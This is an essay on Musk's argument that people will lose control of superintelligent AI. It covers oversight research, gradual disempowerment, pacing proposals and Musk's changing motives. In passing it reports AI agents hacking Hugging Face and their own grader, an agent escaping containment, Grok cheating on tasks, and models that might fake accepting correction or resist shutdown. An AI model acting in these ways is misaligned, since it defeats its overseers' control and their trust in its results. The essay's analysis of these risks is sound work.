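Musk's July 2026 forecasts imply a doubling time of roughly nine months, if parity comes in 2031 and the 1% mark in 2036. At that pace, the gap would be a million-fold by 2046. With a doubling time of two years, it would reach that size in about 2071.

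Each doubling has to add as much machine intelligence as already exists, and the twentieth would add more than 500,000 times the intelligence of all humanity. Chips, electricity or ideas could run short long before that. But the 1% mark needs only seven doublings, and recent progress supports Musk's view. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

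### What "total intelligence" could mean

It is less clear what the totals measure. In 2022 Musk suggested tracking the ratio of digital to biological compute. People can count chips, but nobody knows how many operations per second would match a brain, and estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more. A thousandfold error moves every date in the table by ten doublings, or seven and a half years at the faster pace. Counting chips also misses gains in efficiency, which let a newer model do more with the same hardware.

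In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recommends a different measure for comparing models, called perplexity. It scores how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of what comes next as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one such measure. He also quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for regulating the pace of AI but prefers it to counting compute.

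Perplexity can't support Musk's percentages because it describes a single model and can't be summed across models. For example, a million copies of a model have the same perplexity as one copy.

Someone could instead add up the skilled work that machines do, but a large total would not show that machines have greater ability or control. A thousand people who cannot prove a theorem do not become able to prove it just because there are a thousand of them, and machines have done nearly all the world's arithmetic for decades without governing anything.

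These difficulties cast more doubt on the dates than on the premise. If AI keeps improving and spreading, machines will far exceed people on almost any measure. But share of total intelligence is a poor guide to who has control. The prime minister of India has less than a billionth of the country's intelligence and still governs it. And if there were about 800 billion machines, each as clever as an average person, humans would have 1% of the total intelligence, but no machine would be cleverer than the person supervising it.

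The first premise is about total intelligence, while the second compares a controller with whatever it is trying to control. To connect them, Musk has to assume that individual systems will be far more intelligent than people, or that large numbers of systems will act together.

### The chimpanzee analogy

Musk supports the second premise mostly by comparing people with chimpanzees, which could hardly be in charge of us. Bostrom makes the same point with gorillas, and Stuart Russell, one of the experts consulted about the 2023 pause letter, calls it the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Bostrom also argues that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. In Russell's example, a machine told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once it is off. If the machine is much better than people at planning, it will probably find a way to stay on.

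The analogy shows that a stronger animal can end up at the mercy of a cleverer one that bears it no ill will, but it is less clear that cleverness alone was responsible. People have had much the same brains for at least 50,000 years, and for most of that time they did not decide what happened to chimpanzees, until farming, industry and large states gave them the numbers and tools to clear forests. Their greater intelligence therefore allowed them to gain control, but not immediately. Machines might gain control much faster, since anyone with enough chips can copy them and they can share what they learn, but they would still need access to factories, money and power stations.

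Chimpanzees did not design humans, whereas AI developers design their models and can choose their goals, test early versions and contain the difficult ones. Developers also train the models on human writing, so the models start with detailed information about what people care about.

The reply is that developers do not fully choose how their models behave. Amodei describes a 2026 test in which OpenAI's models broke into the start-up Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody at OpenAI designed the agents to do this.

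The designer's advantage may also shrink as AI takes over the design. In June 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code contributed to its codebase, according to Quartz (2026). People at Anthropic still decide what to build, so that figure does not mean Claude designs its successors. If it did, people would have designed only a distant ancestor of the systems they were trying to control, and they would be closer to the chimpanzee's position.

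### How the less expert govern experts

The second premise is false if "much less intelligent" covers gaps in expertise, because people often control others who know far more than they do. A defence minister who has never commanded troops can dismiss a general, and a jury can decide between two engineers whose calculations it couldn't have made. Institutions make this possible. The minister controls budgets and appointments, the jury hears an opposing expert, and auditors check results they couldn't have produced.

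Musk can answer that the gaps in ability between people are small. A general is cleverer than the minister at some things for part of the day, thinks no faster than the people watching, needs a salary and fears prison. None of this has to be true of a superintelligence, and a country that appointed one as its general would have to find other ways to make it obey. Setting experts against each other also works less well if they are copies of the same system. According to Amodei, agents in the Hugging Face incident sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed.

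Researchers have tried to build a similar institution for machines, called scalable oversight. Trusted, weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, which supervise the next generation once they have earned trust themselves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) modelled this chain with four games between an overseer and a more capable system. At one wide gap in ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed about half the time in a debate game and roughly one time in ten in the other three. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

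A chain of supervision also becomes less reliable with each added generation. If each generation supervised the next successfully 90% of the time, and failures were independent, ten generations would all succeed only 35% of the time.

In 2026, practice lagged behind theory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known research on how people could supervise the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. Laboratories have techniques for containing a model that may be trying to deceive them, and developers have begun applying these to AI agents as they run. No one has yet shown that these techniques can make a powerful, untrustworthy model safe to use.

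This evidence supports a weaker version of the second premise, in which control gets harder as the gap in ability widens and current methods have not kept up. The experiments do not show that control is impossible at any gap. The weaker side did far better in the debate game than in the other games, which suggests that the arrangement matters as well as the gap. The evidence supports little more than the view of Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, whom Huamani quotes, that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity is "an immense challenge".

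### A machine that accepts correction

The Indian prime minister can govern a billion people because most of them accept the office's authority. People might likewise control machines far cleverer than themselves if the machines accept correction.

Russell has proposed bringing this about by building a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are. If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine learns that it was probably about to do something unwanted, so it has a reason to let the person switch it off. This removes the coffee problem, at least while the machine remains uncertain and thinks people know something about their own preferences that it does not.

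*The Oversight Game* (2025) applies a related idea to supervision. It treats oversight as a game between a human and an AI agent, which has to balance its autonomy against safety. The paper proves that, if the game has a suitable structure, the agent can keep oversight to a minimum without losing its safety guarantees. People would then not have to check everything a faster machine did.

Both results hold only for a machine with a certain structure, and developers cannot yet be sure that a trained model has it. A model that only pretended to accept correction would pass the same tests until it had the means to refuse. A more capable machine might become so certain of what people want that it saw no reason to defer to them. Someone might also train or steal a version without the restriction.

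Still, if even one of these proposals worked, it would refute the second premise, that the less intelligent *cannot* control the more intelligent. Nobody, including Musk, has proved that a workable design is impossible. He has good grounds for saying that people do not yet know how to control a superintelligence. To conclude that they cannot, he would have to assume that decades of research will fail, or that superintelligence will arrive before the research succeeds.

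### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control of society even if a superintelligence obeyed them perfectly. The model of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025 does not require any machine to disobey, so it does not depend on the second premise.

Their account of the economy shows how this would work. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Most people can buy coffee because they earn wages for work that other people need, so businesses supply it without anyone having to persuade them. If AI did the work more cheaply, money would go to the owners of AI systems or to the systems' own operations, and production would shift to whatever that money was spent on.

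Kulveit and colleagues identify several pressures in this direction besides the competitive disadvantage of close human supervision. A company can copy its best AI worker for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Governments tax and regulate human labour heavily but have few equivalent rules for AI. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take over, which makes the replacement more likely.

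"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that each change is likely to make others harder to resist. A government could try to protect human workers, but the companies that gained from replacing them would have more money to influence the government and public opinion. The paper calls the comfortable version of the outcome *relative* disempowerment. In the *absolute* version, people also struggle to pay for land, energy and food because machines outbid them.

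Musk's "age of amazing abundance" would be relative disempowerment if people lost their say along with their jobs. His forecast lacked a mechanism by which people with a small share of the world's useful intelligence would end up with a small share of its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues provide one in which people lose influence because nobody needs their work, which could happen before any machine is superintelligent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people working alone will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. Decisions could thus move away from human values while people still held the jobs and signed the documents.

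Musk hopes to make AI safe by giving it good values, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their makers' intentions is not enough. A truthful, curious and kind AI could still replace a human accountant because it costs less.

The argument's weak point is the link between being needed and having a say. Slave economies depended on the labour of people who had no say, and pensioners vote in large numbers although few employers need them. Countries with large oil revenues are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing labour heavily. Saudi Arabia is a monarchy that gives its citizens generous benefits but little representation, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. It seems that losing economic leverage is dangerous for citizens, but that strong institutions can survive the loss for decades. AI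 would test those institutions harder, since it could replace soldiers, officials and journalists as well as taxpayers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume technical progress will continue uninterrupted while humans lose influence. Wars, shortages or political resistance could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect weak resistance, but they do not show that it must fail. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also warns that decreases in control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority.

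A loss that people can reverse is also much less serious than a permanent one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A country that let AI run its ministries but kept trained staff and working paper procedures might meet the first condition but not the second. Musk's percentages do not distinguish that country from one that dismissed everyone who knew how the ministries worked.

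### Past restraint of technology

Musk's third premise is that nobody can stop the development of AI, but people have held back other technologies. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and researchers resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That year the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles and to inspect each other's bases. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

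Arms control has also failed at times. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no provision for inspections, and then ran a vast secret programme to make them.

These cases show that a useful technology does not always advance as fast as it can, but they are less encouraging about AI. Industry had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, few companies stood to make money from recombinant DNA in 1974, and inspectors can count missiles. AI is highly profitable, and a stolen model fits on a set of disks. But its developers need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. The Toda Peace Institute recommends drawing on decades of arms control to design checks that can work between rivals who do not trust each other.

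### Amodei's plan to slow down

In the September 2026 essay that Musk endorsed with "Dario is right", Amodei calls for restraint, but not a halt, to give safety work time to keep up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable enough to learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He fears that, without better safeguards, within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

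His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, because any promise to slow down is worthless if nobody can check it. He cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Democratic countries would then coordinate to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and govern the pace of AI development more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself began with 14 days, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines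 plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, largely to improve the model's security and alignment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. The 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants, so the legal version could still matter.

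### OpenAI's limit on the gap

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a company would have to prove it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each threshold.

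The proposed limit challenges Musk's argument more directly than Amodei's plan does. A slower pace postpones the million-fold gap, while the limit is meant to prevent people from reaching it until they know how to keep control. In principle, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, an ability they lack according to the second premise.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, but a limit on perplexity would apply to one model at a time, so a company could run a billion copies of a permitted model. The limit would also do nothing about gradual disempowerment, which can happen even with models that people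 fully understand.

### Competition and verification

The first objection to all such plans is the collective action problem, or prisoner's dilemma, that Sundar Pichai saw in the 2023 pause. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff without making the world much safer. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, according to Quartz. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also points to financial pressure, estimating that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

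An agreement is the usual solution, but not all the companies want one. Mark Zuckerberg says that each laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, according to Huamani. Competition law may forbid some agreements between the companies that are willing, so Amodei says they will need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from that law a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation can change what is profitable, but he does not trust the companies to police themselves.

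The rivalry between the United States and China is a harder problem. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States would have to threaten to throttle trade to get an agreement. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that restrict its access to advanced chips, and Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI. Beijing may see this as the kind of deal that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions without any deal. That would make a modest slowdown possible, but not a long one.

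Both governments would also need to detect cheating. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. They would find it much harder to tell whether its owner had found a better training method, and better methods account for a large part of recent progress. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore permit more capable models every year. Embedded evaluators could see the methods, but China and the United States would have to admit outsiders to some of their most closely guarded laboratories.

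These obstacles make a long, worldwide halt unlikely in the next few years, but it may still be possible to slow development or influence its direction. According to Constantin, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted environment. The company says this set it back against competitors. Together, the suspension and Anthropic's delay are a small counterexample to the idea that a leading company can never risk waiting. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter with a modest request. As Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the American government to help develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one.

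Amodei agrees with Musk that stopping AI is infeasible, and he also thinks it undesirable. But he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. So someone can accept Musk's third premise literally and still deny his conclusion. Musk needs the stronger claim that people cannot hold development back long enough to learn how to control what they build.

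### A conditional risk

The argument establishes a serious but conditional risk. If machines become far more capable than people, methods of control keep falling behind, and competition prevents anyone from waiting, then people will probably lose control. Each condition is plausible, and the first is more plausible than it was when Musk began making the argument.

The probability of the conclusion depends on the probabilities of the premises, which nobody knows. Suppose the first premise is 90% likely, the second is 80% likely if the first is true, and the third is 70% likely if both are. The probability that all three are true is then about 50%. The chance of losing control would be at least that high, since gradual disempowerment could cause it even if the second premise were false. Other reasonable estimates could give 10% or 80%. Musk's answer to Minton Beddoes, that continued human control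 was "unlikely", is within the range that the argument can support.

Loss of control would be inevitable only if all three premises were certain, or if some other route that nobody could block led to the same outcome. Musk came close to calling it inevitable when he told Patel that it would be "foolish to assume" any way of controlling a million times more intelligence. I agree that it would be foolish to assume a method exists, but people can look for one without assuming that, and Musk's own company, xAI, has at least begun to study the problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that in 2025 xAI treated loss of control as one of its two main categories of AI risk and measured tendencies in its models, such as deception and sycophancy, that might make it worse.

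## Why the position changed: the explanations compared

Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, calls Musk's prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors" a "decade-plus-long view". If so, there is little change to explain. The comparison is that old, since Musk made it on StarTalk in March 2015, and so is its implication that machines will rank above people.

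His attitude and advice did change, though at different times. By September 2018 he had become fatalistic about human control. By 2023 he was building AI himself and now relied on machines with good values instead of people with brain implants. By 2026 he no longer treated the loss of control as bad in itself. The four main explanations differ on when and how his statements should have changed.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected content |
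|---|---|---|
| AI advanced faster than he expected | Changes follow leaps in ability, mostly after 2022 | Nearer dates and more certainty about machine control, but no new view of whether it is good |
| His warnings failed, so he joined what he could not stop | Resignation after failed appeals, then participation | "Nobody can stop it", with continued support for limits that bind everyone |
| He acquired a commercial interest | Changes after March 2023, mostly around fundraising and product launches | Less about danger, more about abundance, and resistance to costly rules |
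| He always aimed to spread consciousness | The goal stays the same throughout | Machine control is acceptable if consciousness survives |

### Faster progress than expected

Musk's fatalism came too early to be explained by rapid progress in AI. He told Joe Rogan in 2018 that the outcome was "definitely" going to be outside human control, four years before ChatGPT was released and when even the best language models had difficulty producing a coherent paragraph. In 2023, after GPT-4 had demonstrated the field's rapid progress, he said only that a superintelligence "could" end up in charge.

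His dates have not moved closer either. In March 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. In July 2026 he expected it to exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, or about 2031. His date for what seems to be the same milestone slipped by two years during 28 months of rapid progress. Both figures are rough, so the slip means little, but someone surprised by the speed of AI progress would be more likely to bring the date forward.

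Progress in AI may explain why Musk talks more often about humans losing control to machines, since interviewers now take the subject seriously, but not why the prospect bothers him less.

### Joining what he could not stop

Musk himself gave this explanation when he launched xAI in July 2023, saying that he could be either a spectator or a participant. Fortune (2023) also quotes him as saying that nobody should want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI".

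In August 2026 Isaacson asked Musk about his apparent swings between calling for a pause and building models. According to the translation in 虎嗅网, Musk replied that AI still threatened humanity's survival, but that no individual could halt the competition, so he could only watch or take part. He said taking part was more meaningful and might give him a practical way to correct the models' faults.

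Musk has given nearly the same account for three years, so he did not invent it for Isaacson. But repetition does not prove it was his real reason, because people also repeat justifications that sound good.

The dates partly support the explanation that Musk changed his position because his warnings had failed. In 2018, well before he founded xAI, he blamed his fatalism on years of failed appeals. The explanation also fits his support for the 2023 pause and for Amodei's slowdown. But he co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, 18 months after his first public warnings and before he asked the governors for regulation, so he was already helping to develop AI before he could know that the warnings had failed.

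Musk also told Isaacson that he had wanted OpenAI to break the hold of the technology giants, and that when it turned commercial it set off the fiercest race in the industry. Researchers who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic in the name of safety and intensified the competition for computing power. Musk found this ironic, but in the translated exchange he did not consider whether xAI might have had the same effect.

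Isaacson has found similar reasoning among other AI leaders. In EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), he says that they feel trapped in a race none of them can pause. If each of them joins because the others will not stop, each also gives the others a reason to join.

By 2026 Musk did not sound reluctant to work on AI. According to Allen, he told Isaacson that he had stayed too long in the Trump administration and should have "focused on AI a little sooner".

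### Why his company should be first

In August 2026 Musk addressed the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He reportedly said that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relays The Information's account of the meeting.

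Landymore objects that if nobody will be able to control the AI, it should not matter who builds it, and compares Musk's reasoning to building the biggest bomb first because nuclear war is coming anyway. Landymore adds that Musk did not even argue that his company was the one to trust, as Anthropic does about itself.

The argument has a gap that Musk could fill. Parents lose control of their children but still influence what kind of adults they become. Similarly, the first company to build a superintelligence might choose its values before losing control of it, and Musk told Patel in February that people could still try to give AI the right values. He may have included the missing steps in the speech, since Landymore's version summarizes another outlet's report.

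The completed argument makes two large assumptions: that the values will last after nobody can correct them, and that Musk's company is better than its rivals at choosing and instilling them. Trying to be first also intensifies the race he warned the governors about in 2017.

### The commercial interest

Musk registered xAI in March 2023. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Tesla also put $2 billion into xAI shares, which became SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX combined in February 2026. SpaceX listed on the stock market on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

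SpaceX sold itself to investors largely as an AI company. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) explains that the company estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of that to AI. SpaceX reports that its AI business made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, while the rest of the company made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. AI accounted for about three-quarters of the company's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concludes that the share offering depended far more on hopes of future growth than on the existing business.

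Anthropic is both a competitor and one of SpaceX's largest customers. cachecow's *SpaceX S-1*, an online discussion thread, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, more than four times what the AI business earned in 2025. Musk was therefore praising a major customer when he endorsed Amodei's essay in September, although a slowdown could also reduce demand for the computing that SpaceX sells.

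In its prospectus, SpaceX warns investors that its AI products expose it to claims over misinformation, deepfakes, bias and "AI deception". It says Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carry heightened risks, including nonconsensual explicit images, and that laws such as the European Union's AI Act could "delay or halt deployment of new systems". A prospectus is supposed to describe risks to investors, so these warnings reveal little about Musk's beliefs, but they do show that rules broadly like those he once requested could now cost him money. According to Phillips, SpaceX also lists Musk's political statements and the media attention he attracts as risks to its share price.

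His statements do not follow the money closely.

| Date | Musk's interest in AI | What he said or did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Owns Neuralink, but no AI laboratory | Said the outcome was "definitely" outside human control |
| March 2023 | Registers xAI | Signed the letter asking for a pause |
| August 2024 | xAI has raised $6 billion | Supported California's safety bill |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | Called it "foolish to assume" that people can keep control |
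| April 2026 | SpaceX is preparing its share offering | Told a jury that AI "could kill us all" |
| July 2026 | SpaceX shares have traded for over five weeks | "Let's enjoy the ride" |
| September 2026 | Anthropic is paying SpaceX for computing | "Dario is right" |

Musk's fatalism in 2018 preceded xAI by four and a half years, so an interest in xAI cannot have caused it. His support for the California bill also counts against the commercial explanation, because the bill was likely to burden xAI, which had raised $6 billion three months earlier. His forecast about control has no obvious sales value either. SpaceX benefits if investors believe that AI will soon be immensely capable, but not if they believe that nobody will be able to control it.

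The commercial explanation accounts better for his change of tone. Much of Musk's wealth had come to depend on AI before he first suggested that people should perhaps leave a stop button alone. By then he also preferred testing by rival companies to testing by officials. But the thinking behind that preference is older. He told Isaacson that legislation takes years while models change from week to week, and he had made much the same complaint about slow regulation to Axios in 2018.

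Musk also tends to recommend remedies that his companies make. In 2018 he advised people to merge with machines while Neuralink was developing implants, and in 2023 he proposed truth-seeking AI while founding a company to build it. A salesman would behave this way, but so would someone who starts companies to act on his beliefs, and the dates are consistent with either explanation.

### Spreading consciousness

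Isaacson (2023) recounts in *The Control Key* a 2012 conversation in the canteen of Musk's rocket factory, two years before his first public warnings about AI. Musk told Demis Hassabis that travelling to Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. SpaceX's prospectus still describes its mission as extending "the light of consciousness to the stars".

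In July 2026 Minton Beddoes told Musk that Mars no longer seemed to be his overall ambition. According to Advanced Television, Musk answered that his real mission had always been to preserve human consciousness and carry it into the far future. He said Mars was a means to that end, and AI had become an important part of that mission.

The aim is therefore old, but both accounts refer to *human* consciousness. Neither shows that he was always content for machines to be in charge, and in 2016 he said he did not love the idea of being a house cat. If the aim stayed the same, his view of AI must have changed, from a threat to consciousness to a way of spreading it. That change still needs an explanation, and he described AI this way only after he had an AI company.

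Ferguson (2026), in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, traces Musk's optimism to Iain Banks's Culture novels. Ferguson objects that Banks assumed limitless abundance and machines whose priorities match those of people, and considers both unlikely. The novels may explain Musk's idea of a good future, but not when he became more optimistic, since he named SpaceX's landing platforms after ships from the series in 2015, months after his remark about summoning the demon.

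### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk testified on 28 April 2026, the opening day of the trial in Oakland of his lawsuit against OpenAI. Roytburg (2026) reports that he told the jury AI "could kill us all". He gave *The Terminator* as an example of a bad outcome and *Star Trek* as an example of a good one. In *Star Trek*, a human captain gives orders to the ship's computer, whereas machines run the society in the Banks novels that Musk recommended to The Economist three months later. He may have chosen *Star Trek* only because every juror would know it.

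Musk also testified about his quarrel with Larry Page. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived. "I said that was insane," Musk told the court, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026).

Musk's testimony counts against the idea that he never minded who carried consciousness into the future. Someone who cared only about its survival could have accepted Page's answer, at least if he expected the AI to be conscious. The testimony is still compatible with what Musk told Patel in February, that AIs on Mars would carry on if something happened to the humans. He could think human extinction would be terrible and still prefer that something survive it.

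Musk had a reason to stress the danger of AI in court, because he was accusing OpenAI of abandoning a mission to benefit humanity. The trial also did not test his opinions about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers.

Musk lost the case. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late, a decision that CTV News reports was unanimous. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

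The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

### xAI's safety record

If Musk joined the industry to make AI safer, xAI should be unusually careful. Under the August 2025 version of its risk framework, xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. That is a lax limit for a company whose safety plan depends on truthfulness. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk once funded, gave xAI a D in its July 2025 safety index, lower than the grades for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

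Before the share offering, several AI safety groups warned investors in an open letter that xAI's poor safety record could affect their view of the combined company, according to WIRED. One of the groups was Guidelight AI Standards, founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley. The letter cited Grok's remarks about "white genocide", the sexualised images it had generated, and reports that only "two or three" people at xAI focused on safety in January, according to AI Directory.

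The letter is not a neutral audit, because the signatories campaign for stricter safety practices and the staffing figure comes from press reports. But SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that authorities are investigating allegations that people used its AI to make explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children.

Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company and SpaceX a few days before the listing. Kim alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, including that Grok might incite discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. These are one side's claims, and neither company had commented when ifeng's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reported the suit. After the listing, a shareholder group complained to the American stock market regulator that the prospectus omitted the departures of many xAI co-founders since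 the merger, according to Bloomberg Government.

Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs in the December 2026 tracker from the security start-up Gray Swan, though it was not the worst model tested. Cheating on a task is very different from taking control of a society, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim to seek the truth. Grok's habit of praising and favouring Musk, which Landymore calls suspicious, is also hard to reconcile with that claim.

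This record undermines the case Musk made to Cursor's staff, because building AI first would make the outcome safer only if his company were better than its rivals at giving AI good values. It does not prove that he was insincere about wanting to influence AI for the better, since a company that starts late and hurries to catch up may neglect a purpose its founder believes in.

### How well each explanation fits

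The failure of Musk's warnings is the best explanation for his fatalism in 2018, partly because he gave that reason at the time, before he had an AI company to defend. His commercial interest in AI fits the timing of his later cheerfulness, but he had already told Rogan in 2018 that he would rather be optimistic and wrong than pessimistic and right. Faster AI progress explains little about his view of control, and a lifelong aim of spreading consciousness cannot by itself explain a change. More than one of these influences may have affected him, and how much each mattered cannot be determined from his public statements.

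Musk's response to a binding law that would cost SpaceX money would be a better test than another interview. He supported such a law in California in 2024, when he had much less at stake. He would face a similar choice over the law that Amodei outlined in November 2026, because its limits on how fast companies may improve their models would also apply to Grok.

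## How such statements affect the debate on losing control of AI

Musk's October 2026 bootloader post had 5.61 million views on X when Torres reproduced it. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. No known study isolates the effect of Musk's statements about machine control on the opinions of voters, officials or AI developers. The closest evidence comes from experiments that tested similar warnings without attributing them to him.

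### Experiments on frightening messages

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They tested a common complaint that warnings of human extinction distract the public from harm AI already does, such as discrimination by biased systems. They registered their analysis in advance and showed news headlines to 10,800 people online across the three experiments. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about its immediate harms to society, and some about its benefits.

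The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more. Warnings like those Musk gave between 2014 and 2023 therefore probably do raise concern, and the complaint that they distract from immediate harms is weak when applied to ordinary readers. It could still be true of legislators, who have time for only a limited number of bills. The experiments measured answers given soon after reading, so they don't show how long the extra worry lasts.

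Their headlines warned of a danger, whereas Musk now says that people will probably lose control and cannot prevent it. Research on health campaigns gives some idea of how much this difference could matter. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on messages meant to frighten people, covering about 27,000 participants. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, but the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired.

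Musk's 2017 warning to the US governors included a proposal to set up a regulator, while his more recent "Let's enjoy the ride" suggests no action. If the health findings apply here, his recent statements should persuade people less than his early ones did, but should not turn them against caution. The findings may not apply well, because a smoker can quit alone, while regulating AI requires people to act together.

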